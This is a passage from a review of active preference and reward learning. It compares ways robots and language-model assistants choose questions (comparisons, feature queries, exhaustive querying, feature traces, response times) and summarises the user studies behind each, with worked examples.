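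The robot updated its posterior after every answer, so later comparisons depended on earlier ones. Participants watched the paths in simulation because running arbitrary paths on a real arm would be dangerous. A safety filter would have removed the worst paths, but a learner trained only on acceptable behaviour can overrate behaviour people would reject.

A simulated person gave the demonstrations instead of the participants, so every participant started from the same flawed posterior. The researchers also gave the robot the true sorting of features, so the study could not show how often a wrong diagnosis would mislead people. As in the demonstration study, they told participants all four aims of the task and repeated them before each condition.

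| Result | Uncorrected, no message | Informed prior, no message | Uncorrected, message | Informed prior, message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward gain over the first condition, in standard deviations | – | 1.36 | 1.55 | 5.84 |
| Average workload, from 0 to 100 | 24.7 | 25.1 | 17.6 | 17.2 |
| Average preference rank, where 1 is best | 2.75 | 3.00 | 2.17 | 2.08 |

The informed prior and the message each increased the normalized reward after ten comparisons (p < 0.001 for both). Each alone helped by about the same amount. Together they added more than the sum of their separate gains, and this interaction was significant (p = 0.002).

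The first row of the table divides the average gain by how much the gain varied between participants, so it measures consistency as well as size. A value of 5.84 means the combination helped nearly everyone by a similar amount, not that the reward rose four times as much as with the informed prior alone. Still, effects this consistent are unlikely to be due to chance, even with 12 people.

It is less clear how the message helped. Besides telling people what to look at, it changed which comparisons the robot chose and how the robot interpreted the answers. In the demonstration study by Merker and colleagues, the benefit of an explanation disappeared when they removed the corresponding change in interpretation. They report no such test for the comparisons, so the comparison results support all three changes together but don't show how much of the gain came from people answering differently.

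The message also helped real people teach the standard learner, whereas in simulation it eventually hindered that learner. One possible reason is that a simulated person attends perfectly to all the features without a message, while a real person watching two moving arms may not, so a hint can help them more. Another is that the study ended after ten comparisons, perhaps too early for a decline to appear.

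With the message, people found the comparisons easier (p = 0.002) and better understood what the robot was trying to learn (p = 0.026). Their workload fell by about seven points. Their ratings of how well the comparisons covered what mattered did not rise significantly. With the informed prior, the robot asked better questions and learned more from the answers, but none of these ratings changed significantly, so people did not notice that the questions were better.

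Comparisons were less work than demonstrations, mostly because they were less physically demanding. Excluding physical demand, the average workload was 20.1 for comparisons and 22.7 for demonstrations, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Participants tended to rank the conditions with a message higher, but the differences among the four conditions were not statistically significant (p = 0.231). One participant said it was easier to teach the robot after learning what the robot was unclear about. Another wasn't sure how much priority to give the named feature over the others, and a third liked balancing the features without being told which to focus on.

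## Asking about every feature

Merker and colleagues' two methods can both miss an unclear feature if the robot misjudges which features are unclear. A robot that asks about every feature on its list doesn't need to make that judgment, so it will ask about the laptop even if the demonstrations seemed to teach that feature well.

When a system asks about every feature, most of the questions may be pointless. Merker and colleagues argue, based on earlier research rather than their own experiments, that presenting many candidate features when only a few matter adds mental load and makes people's feedback worse. Eight feature questions are harder to put up with than one, but people don't seem to dislike such questions in themselves. Georgia Tech reported that 72% of participants in Cakmak and Thomaz's research called them the smartest questions.

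### Comparing mushrooms one feature at a time

*Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (Peng, Sun and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing exhaustive querying. Its main task is choosing mushrooms. In an ordinary comparison, a person sees two mushrooms and says which is better. In a feature-level comparison, they say which of the two they prefer on a single feature, such as colour. Each mushroom has six features (colour, shape, texture, height, weight and smell), so someone who compares everything gives seven answers per pair, one overall and one for each feature.

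The learner assumes a linear reward, here a weighted sum of six feature rewards, such as how much the person likes the mushroom's colour. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula to predict both overall choices and feature-level answers, but for a feature-level answer it uses only that feature's reward.

Feature-level answers show whether green beats brown. They do not show how much colour counts against smell, which the learner has to work out from the overall choices. It therefore fits both kinds of answer at once by minimizing a joint loss:

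Loss = (1 − λ) × loss on overall choices + λ × loss on feature answers

Each loss is the sum of −log of the probabilities that the learner gave to the person's actual answers. If it gave the overall choice a probability of 0.8 and the answer about colour a probability of 0.5, the two terms would be 0.22 and 0.69, so training would adjust the learner more to fit the colour answer. The number λ sets the balance between the losses, and λ = 0.5 gave the best results.

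Asking about every feature only makes sense if people's preferences break down into features. Peng and colleagues give the counterexample of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but has no opinion about bounciness or colour. Their definition of a feature-level answer also doesn't allow for indifference, so a person who doesn't care about smell must still favour one mushroom's smell over the other's.

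### Treating silence as indifference

In Peng and colleagues' method, the person also describes which features drove their choice, and the learner assumes that any feature they left out was irrelevant to it. This assumption is why the method is called "pragmatic", a term for what people convey beyond their literal words. The learner can then make new training examples by swapping the values of the omitted features between the two options and keeping the person's answer.

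Suppose someone prefers path A to path B and explains that A stays farther from the laptop. A runs 10 centimetres above the table and B runs 20. The learner adds an example in which A runs at 20 and B at 10, and records that the person still prefers A. If there are six features and the person mentions only one, the learner can swap the other five in any combination, so a single answer can produce up to 31 extra examples. Peng and colleagues swap only values that appeared in the pair, which is more cautious than assuming that an unmentioned feature never matters.

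However, silence is ambiguous in the same way as a careless demonstration. The person may not care about a feature, or may not have thought to mention it. Suppose the true weights are 0.5 on laptop distance and 0.6 on keeping the cup level, and path A is two units better than path B on both. A is better overall by 2.2, and the person mentions only the laptop. If the learner then swaps the two paths' cup values, A becomes two units worse on the cup and 0.2 worse overall, but the learner would still record it as the preferred path.

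### Simulations with one, three and six relevant features

Peng and colleagues compared four versions of the query:

| Version | Overall choice | Choice on every feature | Description of what mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Yes | No | No |
| All features | Yes | Yes | No |
| Description | Yes | No | Yes |
| Combined | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The simulated people had reward functions that depended on all six features, three of them, or only one. The researchers drew the mushroom pairs at random and measured how much probability the learned reward function gave to the truly best mushroom. In all three settings, the combined version needed the fewest pairs to learn an accurate reward, and the plain version did worst. Dropping either the feature-level choices or the descriptions made the combined version slightly worse. Its advantage was largest when few features mattered, because there were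 more irrelevant features to rule out.

These results are measured by the number of pairs, but ten pairs require 10 answers in the plain version and 70 in the all-features version. Peng and colleagues did not give the plain learner more pairs to make up for this. The simulated people also answered perfectly and always named exactly the features that mattered, so there was no risk of misreading silence.

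A second task used people's descriptions of 20 reward functions, collected for an earlier study. The reward functions were for flights with eight features, such as price, airline and number of stops. GPT-4 turned each description into a list of relevant features. The combined version again needed fewer pairs than plain comparisons did, so the method can work even when people are somewhat imprecise about which features matter.

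None of the four versions targeted its questions. The all-features learner kept asking about colour even after earlier answers had settled it. With three possible values per feature, there are only 18 distinct feature-level comparisons, but five pairs of mushrooms already require 30 answers. Much of the effort of answering may therefore come from repetition, which a robot could reduce by asking about each feature only once.

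### What the 36 participants answered

Peng and colleagues then recruited 36 people online and split them equally among the plain, all-features and combined versions. Instead of expressing their own tastes, participants learned to read a reward function, calculated how tasty a mushroom was under it, and answered 30 queries covering six such functions. As in the simulations, the combined version produced the most accurate rewards, especially when few features mattered.

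The researchers compared the effort of each of the other two groups with that of the plain group:

| Compared with the plain version | All features | Combined |
|---|---|---|
| Harder to describe preferences | Yes (p = 0.02) | No clear difference (p = 0.43) |
| More frustrating | Yes (p = 0.01) | No clear difference (p = 0.19) |
| Took longer | Yes (p = 0.03) | No clear difference (p = 0.41) |

Peng and colleagues say this supports the idea that describing the important features is more natural than giving feedback on all of them. But they also state that the combined group gave descriptions in addition to choosing between whole mushrooms and between features. If so, its members answered all the questions the all-features group did and also wrote a description, so having fewer questions cannot be why they found the task easier.

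Writing the description might have made the feature-level choices easier by getting people to decide first what mattered. The difference could also be due to chance. Each group consisted of different people, and the researchers compared the all-features and combined groups with the plain group, not with each other. A clear difference in one comparison and an unclear difference in the other do not establish that these two groups differed.

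The study provides some evidence that asking about every feature of every pair is a burden. It provides weak evidence that free descriptions remove that burden, and little evidence about going through a list once.

### Asking which one feature mattered

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, add one question to each comparison, asking which feature was most responsible for the person's preference. The person picks the feature from the list, so this one question gives the learner some of the benefit of asking about every feature. The task was learning how someone wants a car to drive, using seven features that included speed, distance from other cars, and position in the lane.

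The answer model favours the feature that accounts for the largest part of the difference in reward:

P(person names feature i) = exp(βwᵢ|φᵢ(A) − φᵢ(B)|) / Σⱼ exp(βwⱼ|φⱼ(A) − φⱼ(B)|)

Suppose the weights in the coffee task are 0.6 on distance from the laptop and 0.8 on distance from the bystander. Two paths differ by 2 units in distance from the laptop and 0.5 in distance from the bystander, and have the same height and tilt. The laptop contributes 1.2 to the difference in reward and the bystander contributes 0.4. With β = 2.5, a value that Basu and colleagues used in their simulations, the person names the laptop 81% of the time, the bystander 11%, and height and tilt 4% each.

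The formula uses the size of the difference but not its direction, so the person's choice of path is needed to show whether they want the arm near the laptop or far from it. The learner treats the two answers as independent given the weights, so a person can name the right feature even after picking the wrong path. Naming one of seven features can provide up to 2.8 bits, compared with one bit for choosing between two paths.

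Basu and colleagues simulated people with 20 sets of true weights, who answered up to 40 queries. The learner picked the queries from a pool of 7,000 by volume removal. When the simulated people made no errors, adding the feature question improved results on all four measures, including how close the learned weights were to the true ones and how much reward the car lost by following the learned weights.

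The feature question also seemed to help people with the comparison itself. In a pilot with a few real users, the estimated rationality coefficient for comparisons was 1.6 without the feature question and 5.65 with it. At those values, a person comparing two options whose rewards differ by 0.5 would answer correctly 69% and 94% of the time, respectively. Basu and colleagues suggest that the pairs were easier, because a learner that asks about features tends to choose pairs that differ in only a few of them.

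Simulated people with realistic errors again taught the learner faster when it asked about features. These simulations gave the two methods different error rates for comparisons, following the pilot, so they don't isolate the value of the feature answers. To isolate it, the researchers ran a further test with error-free comparisons and varied only how reliably people named the feature. Learning ranged from about as good as with comparisons alone, when people named features at random, to much faster, when they always named the right one.

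### An "I don't know" that backfired

When two options differ slightly in many ways, no single feature explains the choice. Basu and colleagues let simulated people skip the feature question when all seven features were about equally likely answers. The learner then used only the overall choice. For one set of true weights, the learner gave a probability of 0.8 to weights close to the truth after 40 queries, compared with 0.6 without skipping.

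The researchers next told the learner when people would skip, so that it could avoid wasting feature questions. This made its model of the person more accurate, but it performed worse. The same probability fell to 0.23, about as bad as with no feature questions.

Basu and colleagues suspect that volume removal interacts badly with the new model. One possible reason is the score's known flaw of favoring questions with unpredictable answers. A learner that also avoids questions people would skip may settle on ones that are just clear enough to attempt, which people would then answer almost at random. The researchers mention information gain as an alternative score but did not test it here.

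Ten students with driving experience then answered 20 queries of each kind, and could skip the feature question. In ten new driving scenes, they chose the driving learned from the richer queries over the driving learned from comparisons alone 74% of the time, and rated it higher on safety and efficiency. They also rated the feature questions useful (5.8 out of 7) and felt they helped with the comparisons (6.3).

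People gave up to 40 answers to the richer queries and 20 to the plain ones, so the result measures the gain per pair of clips watched, not per answer. That is still a sensible measure if watching the clips takes most of the time. Nobody in the study had to go through all seven features, so the good ratings do not apply to exhaustive querying.

### When eight questions are better than two

How many features to ask about depends on how much each question burdens the user and how much a missed feature worsens the result. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) sets out this trade-off for a language model that can ask a user about k of n unknown features before producing a result. The user is better off with fewer questions and with a result closer to what they want. The model has to fill in the features it did not ask about. In this formulation k is always smaller than n, so the model cannot ask about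 every feature.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot has eight features to consider and two of them are unclear. Asking about all eight takes eight questions and finds both unclear features. If the robot asks about only two features, chosen at random, there are 28 possible pairs, so its chance of finding both unclear ones is 1/28, or 3.6%. On average, it misses 1.5 of them.

Now give the robot a detector that flags each unclear feature 90% of the time, and let it ask two questions. It misses 0.2 unclear features on average and saves six questions. If a question costs c and a miss costs m, exhaustive querying is cheaper when

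8c < 2c + 0.2m

which means that a miss has to cost more than 30 times as much as a question. If a question takes 20 seconds of the person's time, the threshold is equivalent to ten minutes. Damaging a laptop costs far more than that, while carrying the cup slightly higher than the person would like probably costs less.

| Strategy | Questions | Unclear features missed, on average | Exhaustive querying is cheaper if a miss costs more than |
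|---|---|---|---|
| Two random features | 2 | 1.5 | 4 questions |
| Detector that is right 50% of the time | 2 | 1.0 | 6 questions |
| Detector that is right 90% of the time | 2 | 0.2 | 30 questions |
| The same, plus one false alarm | 3 | 0.2 | 25 questions |
| Detector that is right 99% of the time | 2 | 0.02 | 300 questions |

The answer depends on the number of features. With 80 features, two of them unclear, the 90% detector saves 78 questions and the threshold rises from 30 to 390. It also depends on how tired people get. If answering eight questions tires people enough that they get 5% of them wrong, while answering two causes no errors, exhaustive querying gets an average of 0.1 unclear features wrong. This halves its advantage and doubles the threshold from 30 to 60.

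An average can also hide a systematic fault. The variance detector tends to miss features that hardly changed during the demonstrations. If one of the two unclear features is always of that kind, the robot misses at least one every time, and the threshold drops to six or fewer questions. Exhaustive querying is most useful against such errors, because the robot has no warning that it needs to ask.

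The table counts a false alarm as one extra question. This understates the harm for the robots that Merker and colleagues built, because those robots also discard what the demonstrations showed about any feature they flag. A robot that flagged all eight features would discard everything it had learned about the reward. Asking about every feature makes sense only if the robot keeps its earlier evidence and adds the answers to it.

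### Features that are not on the list

All of these strategies choose from a list, which can leave a lot out. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen and Zheng (2026) analysed PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,396 people said how much seven attributes of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Features the survey had not asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the seven attributes. Those measures may capture the attributes poorly, so the result does not prove that length matters more to people than, say, accuracy. But even complete answers about all seven attributes would have missed features associated with people's ratings.

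This problem is known as representation misalignment. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, a recent paper on it, cites systems that let users edit the feature set themselves. This works if the user realizes what is missing. A robot can also look for signs of a missing feature in people's corrections.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) assume that designers cannot list in advance everything users might care about. Suppose the robot's list contains only height and tilt, and the arm is about to carry the coffee over a laptop. When the person pushes the arm sideways, neither height nor tilt changes, so nothing on the list explains the push.

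The robot measures this by comparing the person's push, a, with the most efficient push, a*, that would have changed the known features by the same amount:

confidence ∝ 1 / (‖a‖² − ‖a*‖²)

If the person pushes with three units of force sideways and one unit down, the squared size of the push is 10. A push of one unit straight down, with a squared size of 1, would have had the same effect on height. The difference of 9 means low confidence. If the person had pushed only downwards, the difference would have been close to zero and the confidence very high. When confidence falls below a threshold, the robot stops and asks the person to teach it a new feature.

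This confidence serves as the rationality coefficient β, but the robot takes a low value to mean that its features are inadequate, not that the person is unreliable. A clumsy push would also produce a low value, so the robot may sometimes ask for a feature that does not exist.

### Teaching the missing feature

To teach the feature, the person gives several "feature traces". For each one, they place the arm directly above the laptop, where the feature is strongest, and guide it away until they are comfortable with the distance. They don't have to give any numerical values. The learner assumes only that the feature gets weaker along the way.

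That assumption yields a lot of data. In the experiments in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), a trace contained 31 recorded positions on average. Every earlier position should score higher than every later one, which gives 465 ordered pairs for a trace of that length. A small neural network learns to predict these orderings with the Bradley–Terry formula, as if each pair were an answered comparison. A second term in the loss pushes the starting points of all the traces towards the same high value, and the end points towards the same low value.

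The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, uses the earlier push that it could not explain to set the weight, and plans a new path.

Four traces from an expert teacher were enough to learn simple features, such as height above the table or distance from the laptop, but a more complicated feature that discouraged the arm from passing between two objects needed more. Bobu and colleagues also compared the method with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In three tasks with one missing feature each, the rewards learned from traces were closer to the true rewards at every amount of data, even though the demonstrations contained about twice as many recorded positions as the traces.

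Twelve people who were new to the method then taught three features in a simulator, using ten traces for each feature. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to random ones. When the robot was missing only one feature, the novices' features still led to better rewards than expert demonstrations did. This advantage disappeared when the robot had to learn every feature from novices.

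The participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. Someone who pushes a robot's arm away on instinct may find it harder to say what bothered them. Bobu and colleagues note that some features, such as comfort, are hard to show by moving the arm, and that hard limits are awkward to teach with gradual traces. The experiments measured the quality of the taught features and rewards, but not how reliably the robot noticed that a feature was missing.

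A single push can also have more than one explanation. If it moves the arm away from the laptop and closer to the window, the robot has to guess which effect the person intended. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) addresses this by extending feature traces. The person moves an object while the robot's motion stays fixed, so only that object can account for the change.

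## How people answer chosen questions

Targeted, random and exhaustive querying all depend on people giving useful answers. Simulated people usually answer by the formula the learner assumes, so researchers have to ask real people to find out whether the questions are answerable in practice.

### Pairs that look the same

In theory, information gain favours pairs of options that people can tell apart, while volume removal gives its highest score to pairs of identical options. Bıyık and colleagues tested this with 15 people in two simulated tasks (driving a car and tossing an object into a basket) and with 12 people in a reaching task with a real robot arm.

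Participants first ranked the task's features, to encourage them to answer consistently. They then answered 30 comparisons, 15 from each method, in random order and without knowing which method had produced each one. After each comparison, they rated how easy the choice was on a seven-point scale and said whether they could tell the options apart.

People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In the two simulated tasks, they also reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart. At the end of those two tasks, they watched the best path under each learned reward function and preferred the path from the function learned with information gain (p < 0.05).

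Information gain and volume removal both target their questions, and no real person in the study answered random ones. Simulated people in the same paper made only slightly fewer mistakes with information gain than with random comparisons. The real participants may therefore have been reacting mostly to how hard the volume-removal questions were.

### When the robot should stop

Bıyık and colleagues also proved that a robot should stop asking when no question has an information gain greater than its cost. Their proof uses the fact that answers overlap, so on average a question adds no more information when asked later than when asked first. If no single question is worth its cost now, a plan to ask several isn't either.

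The argument depends on the number of questions being fixed, but a robot can decide after each answer whether to continue. Suppose again that it is 90% sure the person wants the arm far from the laptop, so another laptop comparison is worth 0.21 bits. If each question carries a penalty of 0.24 bits, the robot stops under the rule. But there is an 18% chance of a surprising answer, which would make the next comparison worth 0.53 bits. The robot would lose 0.03 bits on the first question and have an 18% chance of gaining 0.29 on the second, so continuing is worth about 0.02 bits on average. Stopping is therefore a small mistake, and the rule is much simpler than planning ahead.

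In simulations, the rule stopped the questions close to the point where total information minus the value of the time spent answering was highest. The researchers did not test it on real people. To use it, a designer would have to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth.

### Questions that show what the robot has learned

A robot may have learned enough about a person's preferences while the person still doubts that it has. In *Here's What I've Learned*, Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey argue that choosing questions by information gain makes this worse, because the questions can look arbitrary or misleading.

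Their example is a robot that puts away dishes. It already knows that the person wants the dishes stacked, but not how high to carry them. To learn about height, it might ask the person to choose between two demonstrations, one where it carries the dishes low and stacks them and another where it carries them high and leaves them unstacked. The robot learns from the answer, but to the person it seems not to have learned to stack.

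The researchers assume that people expect a robot's questions to resemble the behaviour it has learned:

P(Q | z) ∝ exp(−‖(μ, σ) − z‖²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each feature across the paths in question Q. The list z holds the same two figures for the paths the robot would choose under its current posterior. If both paths stack the dishes, σ for stacking is zero, which suggests that the robot is sure about stacking. The robot uses this formula to estimate what the person believes after the last few questions. It then asks the question with the highest

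information gain + λ × (probability the person gives to what the robot has really learned)

where λ sets the balance. In the dish task, it might show one path that stays low and another that starts high, and have both end by stacking the dishes. As the robot learns, the information gain of its questions falls towards zero, so the later questions mostly show what it knows.

Simulated people learned no more about the robot's progress from questions chosen by information gain than from randomly drawn comparisons. The robot learned no more from questions chosen only to reveal its progress than from random ones. The combined method did well at both, although the simulated people interpreted questions by the same formula the robot used, which gave the method an advantage.

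Random comparisons were also easy to answer in these simulations, while choosing questions by information gain led to more "I don't know" answers as the robot learned. This need not conflict with Bıyık and colleagues' finding that information gain reduced mistakes mainly in the early questions, because the questions that remain tend to be harder once a learner has settled the large differences.

Ten people then taught a real robot three tasks. For each task, they answered eight questions chosen by information gain alone and eight chosen by the combined method. They rated the combined method's questions as easier, more revealing and better focused (p < 0.01 for each). They noticed no significant difference in how well the final behaviour matched their preferences.

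Ten other people took part in a second study. In one task, the researchers secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. After 12 questions chosen by information gain, participants were unsure whether the robot had learned each of the three preferences, including the two it had learned. With the combined method, they correctly identified the cup preference as the one it had not learned.

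In the dish task, participants could stop answering questions at any point and put the robot to work. The robot was usually ready after two to four questions. When questions were chosen by information gain alone, participants never trusted the robot enough to stop early, so they answered all 12. With the combined method, they stopped after about six.

The combined method halved the number of answers people gave, although the robot learned no faster from each one. That is a large practical benefit, but the study was small and did not include a robot that only announced when it had finished. Such a robot, or one that named its unclear features as in the work of Merker and colleagues, might have saved as many questions.

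Some participants also didn't know what to focus on when one path got the height right and the other got the stacking right. Habibian and colleagues suspect that a robot should vary one preference at a time when it needs information, but they leave this for later work.

### Label, demonstration and feature queries

A feature query is a direct question about a feature, so the person can tell what it is about. In Cakmak and Thomaz's first experiment, people asked an average of about 41 questions each, most of them feature queries. Of the feature queries, 35% were about whether a feature had to have a certain value ("does the top layer have to be green?"), 28% were about whether a feature mattered at all, and 27% were about whether a certain value was allowed. Only 10% were open questions about which values were allowed. People also pointed, gestured or acted out what they meant in 59% of their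 feature queries.

In a second experiment, 18 people taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, add salt and pour soda. The robot asked two label queries about the cereal, two demonstration queries about the salt and two feature queries about the soda.

| Query type | Average time to ask | Average time to answer | Participants who ranked it easiest | Participants who ranked it smartest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
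| Label | 14.1 s | 3.3 s | 10 | 3 |
| Demonstration | 7.4 s | 24.1 s | 3 | 2 |
| Feature | 9.6 s | 7.2 s | 5 | 13 |

People judged feature queries the smartest, and this preference was significant (p = 0.001), but the differences in ease were not (p = 0.21). Several people misunderstood a feature query and needed the experimenter to repeat it. Excluding them, the average time to answer a feature query falls to 4.1 seconds.

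Most people answered label and feature queries with a plain yes or no, which can conceal a condition. One participant approved a way of pouring cereal but wrote afterwards that it would work only with a full box. Another felt unable to answer yes or no about pouring from different heights because the answer depended on the circumstances. A learner that accepts only yes or no would miss these qualifications.

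The researchers scripted all the robot's questions in advance and used each type of question for only one task. The experiment therefore shows roughly what each type demands of people, but it doesn't test whether a robot should choose questions based on its uncertainty.

People may also decline to answer a question, which then provides no information, however high its score. *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners* (Cakmak et al., 2010) found that people considered a robot more intelligent, more engaging and easier to teach when it asked questions. But Cakmak and Thomaz report from their earlier work that people dislike a constant stream of questions and sometimes ignore one they think is bad.

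### Similar options take longer and produce more errors

Comparisons are harder when the options are alike. *DAPPER* (2025) reports that human participants judged about 60% of the most similar pairs indistinguishable, and none once the difference was large enough. When they did express a preference, they were right more than 80% of the time, even for similar pairs. Letting people say that they can't tell may therefore remove many of the worst answers. The researchers told participants which behaviour to aim for, so the test measured how well people could see a difference rather than how sure they were of their own preferences.

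Similar pairs also take longer to compare. In a study with 20 people, *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that participants rated about 14 single clips a minute but compared 8.7 pairs. In a running task where the two clips in a pair looked very alike, a comparison took more than twice as long as a rating. A learner that asks a third fewer questions saves no time if each one takes twice as long to answer. The question format also affects answering time. In *Beyond Labels* (2026), each extra option added about seven times as much time when people ranked all the options as when they picked one.

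Some researchers have responded by making their questions easier. *CLARIFY* selects pairs that should be easy to distinguish. With 100 answers from real people per run, it produced better behaviour than an earlier method, and people answered its questions more accurately. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) found that people often struggled with the questions such algorithms select, so it let people skip questions and drew more of the comparisons at random. It made both changes together, so it's unclear how much the random comparisons helped.

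### What hard decisions reveal

Avoiding every hard question would be a mistake, because easy decisions can reveal very little about a person's preferences. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, prove this for decisions that are hard because the facts are uncertain. Their theoretical work concerns a learner that observes decisions without choosing which ones it sees.

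Suppose a doctor must decide whether to treat someone for a heart attack. If tests have settled the matter, every doctor makes the same decision, which reveals nothing about how they weigh an unnecessary treatment against a missed heart attack. If the tests are inconclusive, the best rule is to treat when

probability of a heart attack ≥ c

where c is the cost of an unnecessary treatment and 1 − c is the cost of a missed heart attack. A doctor who considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad has a c of 0.1. If this doctor treats a patient whose probability is 12% but not one at 8%, the learner knows that c lies between 0.08 and 0.12.

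To estimate c to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (p ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the threshold are. If patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p is 1, and finding c to within 0.01 with 95% confidence takes about 370 decisions. If cases near the threshold are ten times rarer, it takes 3,700. If the facts are always certain, no number of decisions is enough. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

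This result only seems to contradict the evidence that close calls produce poor answers, because the doctor in the theorem applies the threshold exactly, even when the probability is barely above it. Real people waver in such cases, and how much this matters depends on why the decision is close.

Suppose an arm knows that the weight on keeping the cup upright is 0.6 and has to find out whether the weight on laptop distance is 0.4 or 0.8. With β = 1, three possible comparisons have the following values:

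| How the two paths differ | Chance that the person picks the worse path | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 units of laptop distance | 8% or 23%, depending on the true weight | 0.03 |
| 3 units of laptop distance against 3 units of tilt | 35% | 0.06 |
| 0.3 units of laptop distance | 44% or 47%, depending on the true weight | 0.0006 |

The trade-off between distance and tilt and the choice between nearly identical paths are both close calls, but the trade-off is about a hundred times as informative. It is also twice as informative as the easy comparison, even though people get it wrong more often, because their answer depends on how much they care about the laptop compared with the cup.

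That advantage depends on people answering trade-off questions as reliably as easy comparisons. If β falls to 0.5 for the trade-off, its information gain drops to 0.016 bits, about half that of the easy comparison. The participants who didn't know whether to focus on height or stacking faced this kind of trade-off.

### Learning from hesitation

The time a person takes to choose can indicate how strong their preference is, which the choice alone doesn't show. Psychologists often describe a choice with a drift-diffusion model, in which evidence builds up noisily until it reaches a boundary for one option or the other. A stronger preference makes the evidence build up faster, so a slow answer suggests a weak preference.

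In a simple version of the model, let v be the strength of the preference and set each boundary at a distance of 1. The probability of picking the better option and the average decision time are then

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−2v)) and T = tanh(v) / v

If the preference strength v rises from 2 to 3, the probability P of choosing the preferred option barely changes, from 98% to 99.8%, but the decision time falls by 31%. If v rises from 0.1 to 0.2, P rises from 55% to 60%, while the time falls by only 1%. Hesitation therefore shows that a choice was close, but not how close it was. Timing is more useful for telling a strong preference from a very strong one.

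*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) found that response times add information mainly when preferences are strong. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) reports that, in experiments on people's preferences between images, a learner using both choices and response times did significantly better than learners using only choices. *ResponseRank* (2025) also uses response time as a signal of preference strength, but acknowledges that the relationship is complicated. A person watching two long robot videos may be slow for reasons unrelated to preference.

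If a learner can use response times, easy questions become more valuable, because the speed of a quick answer adds information to the choice itself. Choosing comparisons that people find easy would then be less of a drawback.

### Simulated people with fixed noise

Most simulations give a person the same error rate, or the same β, for every question. This can overstate the value of targeting if the chosen questions are harder than the simulation assumes.

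Suppose half of all randomly drawn comparisons concern the laptop and the rest reveal nothing about it. If people answer correctly 90% of the time, a targeted laptop comparison gives 0.53 bits of information and a random comparison gives 0.27 bits on average. But if the targeted pairs are more alike and people get only 79% of them right, each gives about 0.26 bits, roughly the same as a random comparison. In a simulation that fixed accuracy at 90%, targeted questions would still appear twice as informative.

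Assuming a fixed noise level can also understate the value of targeting. In a pilot by Basu and colleagues, people's comparisons became much more reliable when the learner also asked which feature mattered. Using the same β for comparisons with and without the feature question would have hidden that benefit.

Targeting failed with the crowdsourced answers in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*. The researchers suspect this happened because people's preferences differed. Harder questions might also help to explain it, but the experiment did not separate the two explanations.

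Bıyık and colleagues suggest learning how each person answers along with what that person wants. In a simulation, their learner estimated how large a difference each person needed to tell two options apart. It still learned faster than a learner that made people choose every time, although being given the true value helped further. A single estimate per person would not capture someone who judges distance from a laptop reliably but struggles to weigh that distance against the tilt of a cup. The learner would need to measure reliability separately for different kinds of question.

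## When language model assistants ask for clarification

A user states a request to a language model assistant in words, and the assistant can ask about anything in reply, without needing a pool of recorded paths to choose from. But the request usually makes much of what matters clear, so the assistant first has to decide whether a question is worth interrupting the person for.

### Turning features into questions

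Earlier work used language models mainly to find features and word the questions. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) describes OPEN, a system that learns which news articles a person would like to read. GPT-4 lists ten features of articles, such as whether they discuss science, and ranks them by likely importance. A Bayesian model then keeps a posterior over the features' weights, starting with a wider range for higher-ranked features. Each option in a comparison has two of the ten features, which gives 45 options and 990 possible comparisons. OPEN selects the comparison with the highest information gain, and GPT-4 turns it into an ordinary question with two example articles.

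About 40 people used each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose between 15 pairs of real newspaper articles while the researchers checked how well each version predicted their choices. OPEN's comparisons led to better predictions than comparisons GPT-4 devised alone. The Bayesian model also predicted better than GPT-4 when both were given the same answers. The wording of the comparisons mattered too, since predictions got much worse when people had to read them as coded lists of features.

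The score measured improvement over predictions made before any answers, so the study compares asking with not asking. Choosing comparisons by information gain worked better than letting GPT-4 choose them, but no version drew comparisons at random from the 990, so the results don't show whether information gain beats random choice.

Handa and colleagues also had people rank all ten features by importance, which is a quick form of exhaustive querying. The rankings predicted people's choices poorly, whether the researchers converted them to weights on a linear or an exponential scale. Reducing OPEN's estimates to a ranking also made them less accurate. Someone who ranks science above politics and politics above sport hasn't shown whether they would prefer a science article to one that covers both politics and sport.

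Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein (2024), in *MAPLE*, let the person begin with an instruction, such as a wish for a safe and scenic drive with no hurry. A language model turns this into several plausible sets of weights on ten concepts, including speed, safety and scenery. The learner combines them with the answers to comparisons:

P(w | words, answers) ∝ P(answers | w) × P(w | words)

The researchers drew the comparisons at random, both for this learner and for one that ignored the instruction, to isolate the instruction's effect. Instructions gave an early advantage that shrank as more answers came in. They could also make the learned behaviour worse. In a household task with five answers, the excess cost of the learned behaviour was 1.40 without instructions, 0.67 when a small model called Mistral-7B interpreted them, and 3.90 when GPT-4o-mini did, because GPT-4o-mini badly misread some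 of them.

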